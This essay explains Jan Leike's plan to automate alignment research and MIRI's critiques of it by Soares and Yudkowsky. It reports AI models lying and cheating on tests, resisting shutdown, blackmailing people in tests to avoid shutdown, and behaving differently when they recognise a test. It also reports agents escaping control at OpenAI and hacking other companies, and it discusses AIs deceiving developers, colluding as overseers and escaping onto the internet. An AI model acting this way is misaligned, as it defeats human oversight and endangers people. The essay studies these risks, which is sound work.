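# Nate Soares and MIRI's critiques of using AI to do alignment research

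## Leike's plan and his case for it

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed that people could leave the problem of keeping very powerful AI systems safe to an AI, if they built one capable enough to do the research and aligned enough to rely on for it. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the plan fails because an AI able to do the decisive work would already be dangerous, and people could not safely check its answers.

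Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations unlike its training. This is difficult partly because developers don't write out a language model's behaviour line by line. They first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining, and then adjust it until its answers look right to them. Good answers during training are evidence that the model will behave as intended elsewhere, but they don't guarantee it.

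In 2022 the main method for that second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict what people will like. The language model then writes many new answers, and the developers adjust it towards the kind the reward model scores highly. Leike had worked on early versions of RLHF at DeepMind, and his team at OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that people preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model a hundred times its size that had not been adjusted this way, and that the adjustment took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. But RLHF only works as far as people can tell a good answer from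 a bad one. When they can't, the model may learn to give answers they like even if those answers are wrong.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and has employed Leike since 2024. MIRI, where Soares is president, is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and it was worrying about smarter-than-human AI long before language models became a concern.

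### The minimal viable product

Leike set out the plan on his blog in March 2022. He borrowed the term "minimal viable product" (MVP) from start-ups, where it means the simplest version of a product that people can use. An alignment MVP would be an AI aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning stronger AIs. Leike summarized the plan on the forum LessWrong by saying that researchers can succeed with something less ambitious than solving the alignment problem once and for all.

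Leike argued that humanity can currently solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and that a complete solution to alignment may not be within that fraction. Researchers who aim directly for one could therefore spend their careers on something out of reach. He thought it would be easier to build an AI helper that expands the set of problems people can solve. If a complete solution exists, the helper's work can lead to it in stages, and Leike didn't think it mattered whether people or machines took the last step.

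Leike wrote that the AI helper needed to be smarter than the models of 2022 but not smarter than the best human experts, because it would also work faster and many copies could work in parallel. Even if its ideas about alignment were on average no better than a competent researcher's, researchers could ask it for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best one, which might be very good. This relies on Leike's view that recognising a good idea is often easier than having one.

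Leike also thought that the field was short of people. He and his colleagues had more projects they wanted to pursue than researchers to pursue them, and money can buy computing power much faster than it can produce experienced researchers. With an automated alignment researcher, meaning an AI system that carries out alignment research with little human help, an organisation could make progress on alignment by buying computing power. Leike later said in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that automating 99% of the tasks would multiply research output by a hundred, and automating 99.9% would multiply it by a thousand. If AI takes over a share *p* of the tasks, and people's time is the only limit on the rest, the same staff can get through 1/(1 − *p*) times as much work. At 90% the gain is only tenfold, so most of the increase comes from automating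 the last few tasks.

Leike argued that the helper doesn't have to be fully aligned either. Alignment research consists largely of reading, writing, reasoning and coding, so the system can do it without acting in the outside world or using the open internet. It also doesn't have to tell people everything it knows about a topic, as long as it sometimes tells them something useful. Leike therefore thought that if people can recognise a good alignment proposal, perhaps with help from an AI they trust, RLHF and its planned extensions might make the helper aligned enough without any fundamentally new ideas. He conceded that a closely related system might speed up general AI progress more than it speeds up alignment research.

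Leike thought the AI of 2022 was nowhere near doing alignment research better than people. But it was getting good at writing code, and he expected that a capable model trained on the alignment literature could at least discuss ideas and suggest new ones, which gave his team a place to start.

### OpenAI adopts the plan

In August 2022 Leike and two colleagues, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, presented the idea as OpenAI's strategy. The strategy had three parts: training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate AI, and training AI to do alignment research.

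Human feedback was the part of the plan that already worked. AI-assisted evaluation was meant to keep it working on harder tasks, mainly through recursive reward modelling, in which people judge a model's work with the help of other models. People struggle to judge a summary of a book they haven't read, so OpenAI trained a model that could summarise the chapters for them. Another model criticised its own answers, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws in the answers.

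Leike and his colleagues turned to automated research because they did not expect the other two pillars to be enough. They knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought finding one was likely to be very difficult. They also expected problems that current systems did not yet show. So they proposed to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and to hand the work over gradually. AI would think up and test more of the new techniques, and human researchers would spend more of their time reviewing the results. Eventually people could "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor", and each generation of systems would work with people to make the next one better aligned.

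They gave reasons to expect that such a helper would be easier to align than AI in general. It needs human-level ability only in the fields relevant to the research. A language model already contains a great deal of information about human values from its training text, and the models of 2022 were not agents with goals of their own in the world. OpenAI named InstructGPT, the code-writing model Codex and the web-browsing model WebGPT as systems whose later versions might become research assistants, and planned to let outside alignment researchers use any model that proved useful.

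### Five reasons for optimism

On 5 December 2022 Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), gave five reasons for thinking that this would work:

1. AI had developed in a favourable direction. A few years earlier the likely route to human-level AI seemed to run through agents that learn from scratch by playing games. Such agents would chase simple scores, such as winning or surviving, and would know little about what people value. Language models looked like much better material, and the early evidence on aligning them was encouraging.
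2. The goal is modest. OpenAI was trying to align one system that could make more alignment progress than people can, and was leaving the remaining problems for later.
3. Evaluation is easier than generation, in alignment research as in many other fields.
4. Researchers can iterate. They can measure how well a method works, improve it and measure again.
5. Language models will become smart enough to do useful alignment research.

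Leike was optimistic, but he held that developers must always show that a new system is sufficiently aligned, and not assume it is because the previous system was. Readers who discussed the post on LessWrong highlighted a related point, that people have to mistrust what the model does anyway and should discard whatever they cannot rigorously evaluate. Leike was therefore not asking anyone to trust an AI's claims about how to align its successors without checking them.

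Leike's argument depends more on iteration than its place in the list suggests. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said of the whole approach, "I think it's pretty likely going to work, actually." He granted that aligning a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any person, might be beyond anyone now alive. But he said researchers instead have to align the next model, which is only somewhat more capable than the last, and then use it to help with the one after. The approach works only if those steps stay small enough for the lessons of one to apply to the next.

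### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) stated the team's goal as "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work and align superintelligence step by step. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. It aimed to solve the core technical problems in the same period, by mid-2027. Its definition of a solution included evidence good enough to convince other experts in machine learning and safety.

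The announcement also described how the team would align the first automated researcher. The team needed a training method that still worked on tasks people find hard to judge, in which AI systems helped supervise other AI systems. It would then check the resulting model with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

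The team lasted less than a year. Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team within days. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. If they are right, nobody tried the plan at the scale OpenAI had announced, and the team's end is little evidence of whether the plan was sound. On 28 May, according to *The Breaking Point* (2025), Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". His new team would work on automated alignment research, scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided) and weak-to-strong generalisation (getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker supervisor).

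### The plan in 2026

In January 2026, Leike restated the goal in *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that aligning a superintelligence directly may be extremely difficult, but people need only build a model that is "as good as us at alignment research" and that they trust more than themselves to do the research well. He argued that people will be able to follow what such a model is doing because alignment research is their own field. He also argued that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, a model as good as they are could too.

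In 2022 Leike was content with a helper that sometimes said something useful, but in 2026 he wanted one more trustworthy than the researchers themselves. His argument has also become narrower in one respect. He first motivated the plan by the possibility that people might never solve alignment alone, but inferring machine ability from human ability works only if people could have solved it. If they couldn't, the plan still depends on each generation of helpers improving on the last.

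Leike had two kinds of evidence for his confidence. The first was that recent models had become easier to align than he had feared. Early in 2025, several companies' models were lying or cheating on tests often enough that he wrote a worried memo to his colleagues. Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. On that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models from that May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. Leike called the measure very imperfect. He also said this was all alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce.

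His other evidence was the work that Claude was already doing. It wrote almost all of his team's research code, ran most standard experiments with little help and did most of the transcript reading. Claude models had passed the alignment team's research brainstorming interview since Claude Sonnet 3.7. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This gives a rough estimate of how much talent computing power could replace, an exchange Leike had predicted in 2022, though it is still far from a hundredfold gain.

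Both companies held a version of the plan in the late summer of 2026. Anthropic's was close to the original. In April the company set nine copies of Claude to work on weak-to-strong generalisation, with little guidance about what to try. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the copies of Claude closed 97%, for about $18,000. Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, and cautioned that most alignment problems are less neat.

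A follow-up in August covered ten known failings of AI models, including deception and flattery. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise fixes, and the best of Claude's methods beat theirs. These failings, too, already had public tests. Still, Leike's forecast that language models would become smart enough to be useful has held up well. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which introduced the August results, Anthropic said it was continuing this work because safety research needs automation to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

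OpenAI's goal is now broader. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, the company said it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, working under human supervision on both "deep learning and alignment". The Superalignment team had hoped to solve alignment by mid-2027, which is earlier than OpenAI now expects to have the automated researcher. OpenAI says it has already built a research "intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

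OpenAI says one reason for the project is that it could help with alignment, and that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It also says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in an essay published the same day, *An Alien Mind* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026) that Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences.

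## The case made by Soares and Yudkowsky

Leike's plan works only if what researchers learn from each model applies to the next. Soares and Yudkowsky expect those lessons to stop applying at about the point where AI becomes dangerous, and they think nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

### The sharp left turn

In mid-2022 Soares predicted that some team will eventually build an AI whose skills carry over to fields far from its training. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, without being trained for its most impressive feats. Humans similarly reached the Moon even though evolution never selected them for rocket engineering. Soares expects that the AI's good behaviour will not carry over in the same way. He calls the point at which this happens the sharp left turn.

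Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, partly by giving them hunger and sexual desire. While they understood little about the world, following those desires mostly led to children. Their descendants eventually became clever enough to understand what evolution had selected them for, but they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children. Soares thinks that developers who reward an AI for good behaviour may likewise end up with an AI that wants something other than to behave well, where pursuing it happened to produce good behaviour during training.

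Soares explains the difference by arguing that accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, so an AI learns the same general lessons about how to reason and get things done from many different tasks. Nothing comparable, in his view, pulls its goals towards the ones its developers intended. He also argues that greater ability can undo earlier training. An AI that has learned to accept being switched off may resist once it can work out that it would achieve most goals better by continuing to run.

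He illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains its AI in video games. The AI learns to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities grow rapidly. What it learned about avoiding reasoning errors still works, but it begins to resist shutdown and to deceive the staff when that helps.

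Soares also expects much of an AI's ability to come from outside its training, just as human skill comes largely from culture and textbooks rather than genes. People have had much the same brains for 100,000 years, and in that time they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. An AI that built on its own discoveries in a similar way could become much more capable without going through the training that developers use to correct it. It would not necessarily have to redesign itself, since humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

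Some people object that a government or another large organisation would have a slightly weaker AI first, which would stop any single system from taking control of the future. Soares replied that humans, the only example available, abruptly outdid other animals on measures such as flying speed and the weight they can carry. His opponents answer that natural selection is a clumsy designer, or that humans gained their advantage by inventing culture, which nobody can invent again. Soares listed these answers but chose not to argue with them, saying he was summarising his position, not defending it. His prediction is clear, but the post offers little to persuade readers who doubt that human evolution is a good guide to AI.

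### Nine plans that miss the problem

Soares followed this in July 2022 with *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. The post has no entry on OpenAI or Leike, though people often cite it against OpenAI. It consists mostly of imagined conversations with other researchers, and Soares warns that he has probably misunderstood some of those researchers. For each plan, he asks whether it would solve the sharp left turn, avoid it or assume it away.

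Soares counted at least nine approaches that avoided the problem or assumed it away. In his view, about three lines of research that MIRI supported were attacking part of it, and one or two others might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. One of the nine was a proposal to train AI to be truthful, and a co-author replied in the comments that it had never aimed to solve the hard part of alignment. Soares's count is evidence that little work was going into the problem he considered central, but not that the nine plans would fail at their own goals.

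The criticism in the entry on Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, is the easiest to apply to Leike. Drexler proposed dividing the work among specialised AI services, none of which would have goals of its own for the future. Soares replied that either the separate systems would be too limited to matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He also expected somebody else's unrestricted AI to end the world before the restricted systems could save it.

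Soares did not apply this to an AI built only for alignment research, but it is a reasonable inference from what he wrote. A narrow AI of this kind will lack the understanding of minds that the problem requires, and developers will have to align any AI that has that understanding before they can use it. The inference assumes there is no useful middle ground, but Leike's plan depends on there being one.

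Another entry concerns eliciting latent knowledge, a proposal to train a second AI to report what the first one knows, so that developers can catch the first planning to deceive them. Soares thought the second AI would lose track once the first developed its own concepts. To keep up, the second AI would have to be very capable itself, and the developers would need a way to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn. OpenAI's proposal to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems would face the same difficulty, at least once the supervised systems are far more capable than people.

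### The first critical try

Yudkowsky set out his side of the case in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI also publishes on its website. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Yudkowsky thinks aligning one is possible, and writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AI that did something decisive with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

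He worries that researchers won't get the retries that science normally allows. The first critical try is the first time somebody runs an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but if they fail on the first critical try, they won't get another. Even an AI without permission to do anything dangerous could get onto the internet without authorisation and pay somebody to assemble what it needs, or break into enough computers to build an AI smarter than itself.

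Yudkowsky gives several reasons why success with weaker systems wouldn't guarantee success with stronger ones. Developers can't let an AI do lethal things and then correct it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. They also can't rehearse the decisive task a thousand times. A more intelligent AI has options that a less intelligent one lacked, so new problems can appear and old ones can return after seeming to be fixed.

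One of the problems that superintelligence brings is an AI that deliberately looks aligned to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky guesses that this would emerge about midway through the sequence of problems. If so, around half of them would first appear when the AI may already be deceiving its developers.

Developers can try to provoke these problems early, as the Superalignment team planned to do by deliberately training misaligned models. Yudkowsky agrees this could help. But researchers would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in a weaker system, and find solutions that still work on the stronger one, and he doubts they would manage it.

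A company could avoid the critical try by building only systems too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but would not stop a less careful company from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that whoever first builds a powerful AI must use it for a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to illustrate how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks any AI that could act on that scale would be powerful enough to pose a threat.

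This argument also applies to Leike's helper, even though it would write research papers and code, because its research protects people only if somebody acts on it, most likely by building a stronger AI that is properly aligned. That AI would be the first critical try. If Yudkowsky is right, the helper can improve the odds on that try, perhaps by a lot, but it can't remove the need for one.

### MIRI's statements on Leike's plan

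MIRI first responded publicly to OpenAI's plan in December 2022, when Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky, wrote *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* on their behalf. Soares and Yudkowsky strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish a plan and urged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. They disagreed with the plan itself, which Bensinger described as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". He didn't explain why they disagreed. Instead, he invited readers to write down their own criticisms first, to test whether the field could find the flaws without MIRI's help.

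Leike replied in the comments that he would be very excited to see more critiques. He linked to his five reasons for optimism, though he didn't expect them to persuade most people there. One reader responded with a critique, pointing out that under the plan OpenAI must either hold back each new model until it has aligned the previous one or rely on the previous one not killing anybody in the meantime. The reader saw no procedure at OpenAI for holding a model back.

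Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in TIME on 29 March 2023 that OpenAI's declared intention was to "make some future AI do our AI alignment homework", and that nobody had proposed a plan for building such powerful AI and surviving.

Soares gave a fuller argument that October in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He argues that AIs will be able to help with capabilities research long before they can help with alignment, that officials won't be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and that even a good theory of how an AI thinks has to work on the first real attempt.

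He compares this to choosing a dictator. Before giving Bob power over a country, you might make him mock dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job, so his good conduct reveals little about what he would do once he commanded the army. Developers can try to simulate such an opportunity for an AI, but they need a theory to judge whether the simulation is close enough to the real situation, and they can't properly test that theory until the AI is in that situation.

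Soares's other example is Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries. An engineer who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would still miss. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

An automated alignment researcher wouldn't remove this obstacle, because a theory has to work the first time it is really used, whoever came up with it. But Soares adds that an imperfect theory can be good enough for some tasks, as Newtonian mechanics is for putting a satellite into orbit. He therefore prefers the least ambitious task that would make the world safe. Leike has a similar reason for aiming at a human-level researcher instead of a superintelligence. Soares and Leike disagree about whether existing methods can reach that target.

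### The 2025 book and after

Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. According to the online *Resources for Chapter 11*, the book's eleventh chapter discusses whether people can simply direct AI to solve alignment for them. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a human-level AI could not solve it, and would say so if it were honest. In their view, solving alignment requires an AI that surpasses humanity's geniuses, and people shouldn't build or trust such an AI until they have solved alignment.

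In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky write that Anthropic now seems to treat using AI for alignment research as central to its strategy. They argue that an AI would have to be very capable to solve alignment. People who work on the problem directly tend to conclude that they need to understand intelligence much better, and scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years. An AI that could finish the job would also be capable of strategy and deception, and people would struggle to tell its honest solutions from traps.

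Leike doesn't share this judgement about how difficult alignment is. He hopes that many copies of a competent researcher might be enough.

In the supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that companies would learn from their mistakes. They imagine a young AI that regularly tells its developers it will betray them when it matures. The developers blame alarmist writing in its training data and train it to stop saying such things, until they have practically taught it to deceive them. Leike's step-by-step approach would fail in that case even if progress were perfectly gradual, because the developers would have suppressed the warning without fixing its cause. In shorter answers on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they add that partial alignment is still likely to be catastrophic, and that AIs smart enough to matter would probably collude if set to oversee one another.

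On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recounted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August the situation turned out to be much worse than the first announcements had implied. The episode fits MIRI's view that current training doesn't reliably keep capable agents within bounds. But people survived these failures and could study them afterwards, as Leike's approach requires.

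Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

### What MIRI recommends instead

When Soares and Yudkowsky rejected OpenAI's plan in 2022, MIRI had no plan of its own for solving alignment. A reader of the December challenge asked what MIRI's plan was, and a MIRI employee answered, "we don't currently have one." MIRI had committed fully to its own research programme from 2017 to 2020, then concluded that progress was too slow. It was now funding any idea with "a tiny scrap of hope". The employee advised companies already building AGI to look for the pivotal act that would be easiest to align an AI to perform.

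In July 2022 Soares called good enough global coordination "a win condition" but said the world was nowhere near it and would still need technical solutions. By October 2023 he was recommending that people "stop entirely" and look for another route to a good future. One possibility was uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. He considered this dangerous too, but thought the dangers were easier to overcome. His fallback was to turn AI back into a science of how minds work, provided something stopped people from using the results to build a catastrophic AI first.

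MIRI has since put most of its hope in governments. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say in *The Problem* that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. The book's website recommends against the whole current approach to building AI, including for companies that want to stay at the frontier to do alignment research. Soares thinks nobody can safely build the kind of AI that Leike's plan requires, but MIRI's alternative depends on the kind of coordination that he thought unachievable in 2022.

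### The case for gradual progress

Leike's main reply is that he sees no abrupt change coming. In *Alignment is not solved* he wrote that the automated alignment researcher will come from many small improvements to existing models, "a transition that looks pretty continuous". Developers can then adjust their safeguards as they go.

He had an example of this working. In early 2025 most leading models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made training data to counter this kind of behaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate fell to essentially zero. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, so Anthropic also looked for signs of that. It found and removed a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 more aware of tests. The finished model was less aware of tests and better behaved.

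Soares had said in 2022 that he wouldn't count such results against his view. He expects AIs to score better and better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, giving people a false sense of security. He acknowledged that this makes his view inconveniently hard to test. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify which levels. Leike's evidence therefore doesn't refute Soares's view, but nothing seen so far gives it much support either, because it allows for steady improvement until the disaster.

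Other critics dispute the comparison with evolution. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, thinks animal breeding is a better analogy, because a breeder can watch for a trait and select for it, whereas no one was selecting humans for caring about spreading their genes. He thinks people carefully bred for friendliness and obedience would probably have those traits across the range of present human behaviour, though they might not keep them if their abilities went far beyond that range. If he is right, training could produce a trustworthy human-level researcher, which is all Leike wants from it, even if it couldn't produce a trustworthy superintelligence.

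The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay that doubles as a review of the book, is also more hopeful about using AI labour safely. He wants developers to control both what AIs are motivated to do and what options they have. An AI with imperfect motives may still do useful work, as long as it has no good opportunity to cause a disaster.

Some critics accept that a big jump in ability would be dangerous and propose dividing it into small ones, with each generation of AI aligning a slightly more capable successor. Whether this helps depends on how reliable each step is. If each step independently had a 98% chance of preserving alignment, alignment would survive 34 steps only about half the time. At 99.9%, it would survive about 97% of the time. The chain also has to start with an aligned AI, and an AI that is merely too weak to do harm may look the same.

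Opinion among researchers has moved towards the optimists. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough.

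Their confidence is based largely on language models, and a different kind of AI might not develop so smoothly. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) still holds that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is different from language models and more powerful. If somebody builds an AI that learns that way, its arrival could be the abrupt change Soares predicts, even if progress had been gradual until then.

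Leike himself claims continuity only up to the human-level researcher. He says alignment is unsolved for models whose actions people can no longer understand. He also writes that AI has begun to automate AI research, so capabilities may improve much faster and leave little time to learn how to align a superintelligence.

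## Is an AI that can do alignment research already dangerous?

Leike's plan requires a period when AI can help with alignment but can't yet overpower the people using it, or at least wouldn't try to. Whether that period comes, and how long it lasts, depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: helping with alignment research, speeding up capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful), and overpowering people.

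Leike would like AI to help with alignment research before it speeds up capabilities research or becomes able to overpower people. If capabilities research speeds up much earlier, companies will reach dangerous AI with alignment even further behind than it is now. If AI can overpower people before it is useful for alignment, developers will have to trust it without having had its help in making it safe to trust.

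An AI that could overpower people might not try to, but Soares and Yudkowsky expect it would, because they think training won't give it the goals its developers intended. Their answer to Leike therefore makes claims about both the AI's abilities and its goals, and evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

### Soares's first obstacle

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares imagines researchers seeing in detail how a language model produces its answers. He expects them to find a mess of coincidences and hacks. They would have to untangle it to learn how to aim the AI properly, but an untangled AI would also reach correct conclusions faster and make fewer mistakes. Soares guesses that the faults that limit an AI's capability are easier to spot than the faults in its aims, so the first big gains would be in capability. Alignment would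 always lag behind capability, because someone nearby could use each new insight to build a stronger system.

He expects the same of AI research assistants. He thinks they will be able to help with capabilities "long before" they can help with alignment, and that once they can help with alignment, they may not want to. He points out that humans wouldn't willingly breed themselves into a species that cared only about spreading its genes.

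RLHF partly supports his view. Leike considers it the biggest success in AI safety so far, and he told Rob Wiblin in a 2023 interview for 80,000 Hours that its commercial value had been good for the field. Some critics call RLHF capabilities progress because of that commercial value. Leike answered that it teaches a model hardly any new skills and mostly gets it to use the ones it has. But RLHF also helped make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted, so an alignment method can speed up the AI race even if it doesn't make a model smarter. Leike thought it would probably have been better to release ChatGPT a little later.

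Michael Nielsen (2025), of the Astera Institute, also thinks much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks very powerful AI would be dangerous even if humans kept control of it, because it would make destructive technologies easier to create.

One reader answered Soares by citing the Wright brothers, who spent years improving their gliders and worked out how to steer once they had one that flew well enough. Capability may likewise have to come first in AI, because people can learn little about controlling a machine that barely works. Soares partly agrees, writing that alignment will be much easier once people have a real AGI to study, but that destroying the world will be much easier too. Gliders carried less risk, because a crash killed at most the pilot and other people could try again.

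Leike's account of the work gives some support to the order Soares describes. On AXRP, he divided an alignment researcher's tasks into two groups. One is ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments, which people also do to make AI more capable. The other is specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve human oversight. Leike expected the whole field to automate the engineering and saw his team's job as automating the rest.

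He did not find this alarming, for two reasons. First, training a much stronger model takes months, and in the meantime researchers can use the one they have. Second, far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so if AI helps both groups equally, the smaller group gains more. That is true if each group gets the same number of AI workers, but if each group's output grows by the same factor, alignment stays just as far behind in proportion. The outcome depends largely on how companies divide their computing power, and OpenAI reportedly never gave the Superalignment team the share it had promised.

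Leike doesn't think abandoning the plan would help. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his position, models that can do machine-learning research are coming anyway, and he wants at least as much of their work to go to safety as to capabilities. He thinks only automated researchers could keep up if AI starts improving very quickly.

### Yudkowsky's red and blue cars

Yudkowsky's objection is about how much intelligence alignment research requires. In September 2021 he discussed it in writing with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, while Soares moderated. Ngo suggested that an early AI could save the world by making progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this was one of the more dangerous things to ask for. He said an AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, and that he would rather have one design tiny machines.

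Ngo thought that solving intellectual problems might be safer than acting in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, and that the two abilities have too much in common to separate. He compared separating them to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Even if its developers never showed it a blue car, it would have learned the skills needed to drive one.

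He made an exception for mathematics. If one computer-checkable proof could save the world, he said, the obvious research would be to try to build an AI that could find it. He could also accept that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended. Science worried him more because an AI doing it must form theories about the real world and plan experiments, and because people have to judge the results.

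Yudkowsky also thought that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics probably wouldn't destroy the world if it had the general intelligence of a "village idiot". He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He expected AI to remain roughly human-like for less than five years before somebody could make it catastrophic just by running it with more computing power.

Ngo replied that people seek power largely because evolution gave them drives to do so, and that an AI might become an excellent scientist without those drives. It might also be good at experiments lasting hours or days but lose track of what it was doing over a month, because nobody had trained it to work for that long. This second safeguard lasts only while developers have no reason to remove it, and they now have a strong commercial reason. OpenAI's research agents can already complete some tasks that would take a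 skilled person several days.

### From hard science to dangerous goals

Yudkowsky admitted to Ngo that he had not had much luck explaining what these abilities have in common. Barnett and Gillen, two MIRI researchers writing for themselves and not for the institute, later gave a more detailed argument in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024). They consider an AI that can do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and they expect useful alignment research to be that hard.

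They begin with how people would give such an AI its task. Nobody can list the steps to a discovery that nobody has made, so people have to describe the result they want. The AI will meet obstacles that its developers didn't foresee. Preparing a response to every possible obstacle would take far too much computation, so a successful AI will keep the result in view and work out a new route whenever something blocks the old one. Barnett and Gillen define this kind of goal as one for which

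MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

Here *a* is what the AI does early on, *s* is the later state of the world, *g* is whether the AI achieved its goal, and ε is a small number. MI is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The condition means that once you know how the world turned out, knowing what the AI did early on tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. Curing cancer is a goal of this kind, but always acting kindly isn't, because success depends on the actions themselves.

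An AI can have both kinds of goal, and Barnett and Gillen don't claim that it would use any means necessary. But they expect simple rules to fail against a system searching for ways to succeed. A rule against false statements, for example, still lets it mislead people with true ones. The AI will also have to learn new facts and skills during the project, which puts it in situations its training didn't cover. Like Soares, they think good behaviour during training is compatible with many goals. The AI will therefore probably pursue something its developers didn't intend, and will be good at getting around obstacles.

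The argument applies only above a high threshold. Barnett and Gillen are discussing an AI that makes research thirty times faster, which they calculate would require it to do 97% of the work. They accept that an AI that writes fairly simple code can be both useful and safe. Leike's targets of 99% and 99.9% are above their threshold. But an AI that did 90% of the work could still let researchers do ten years' work in one, and the argument doesn't show that such an AI would be dangerous. An AI at that level may be the middle ground that Leike needs.

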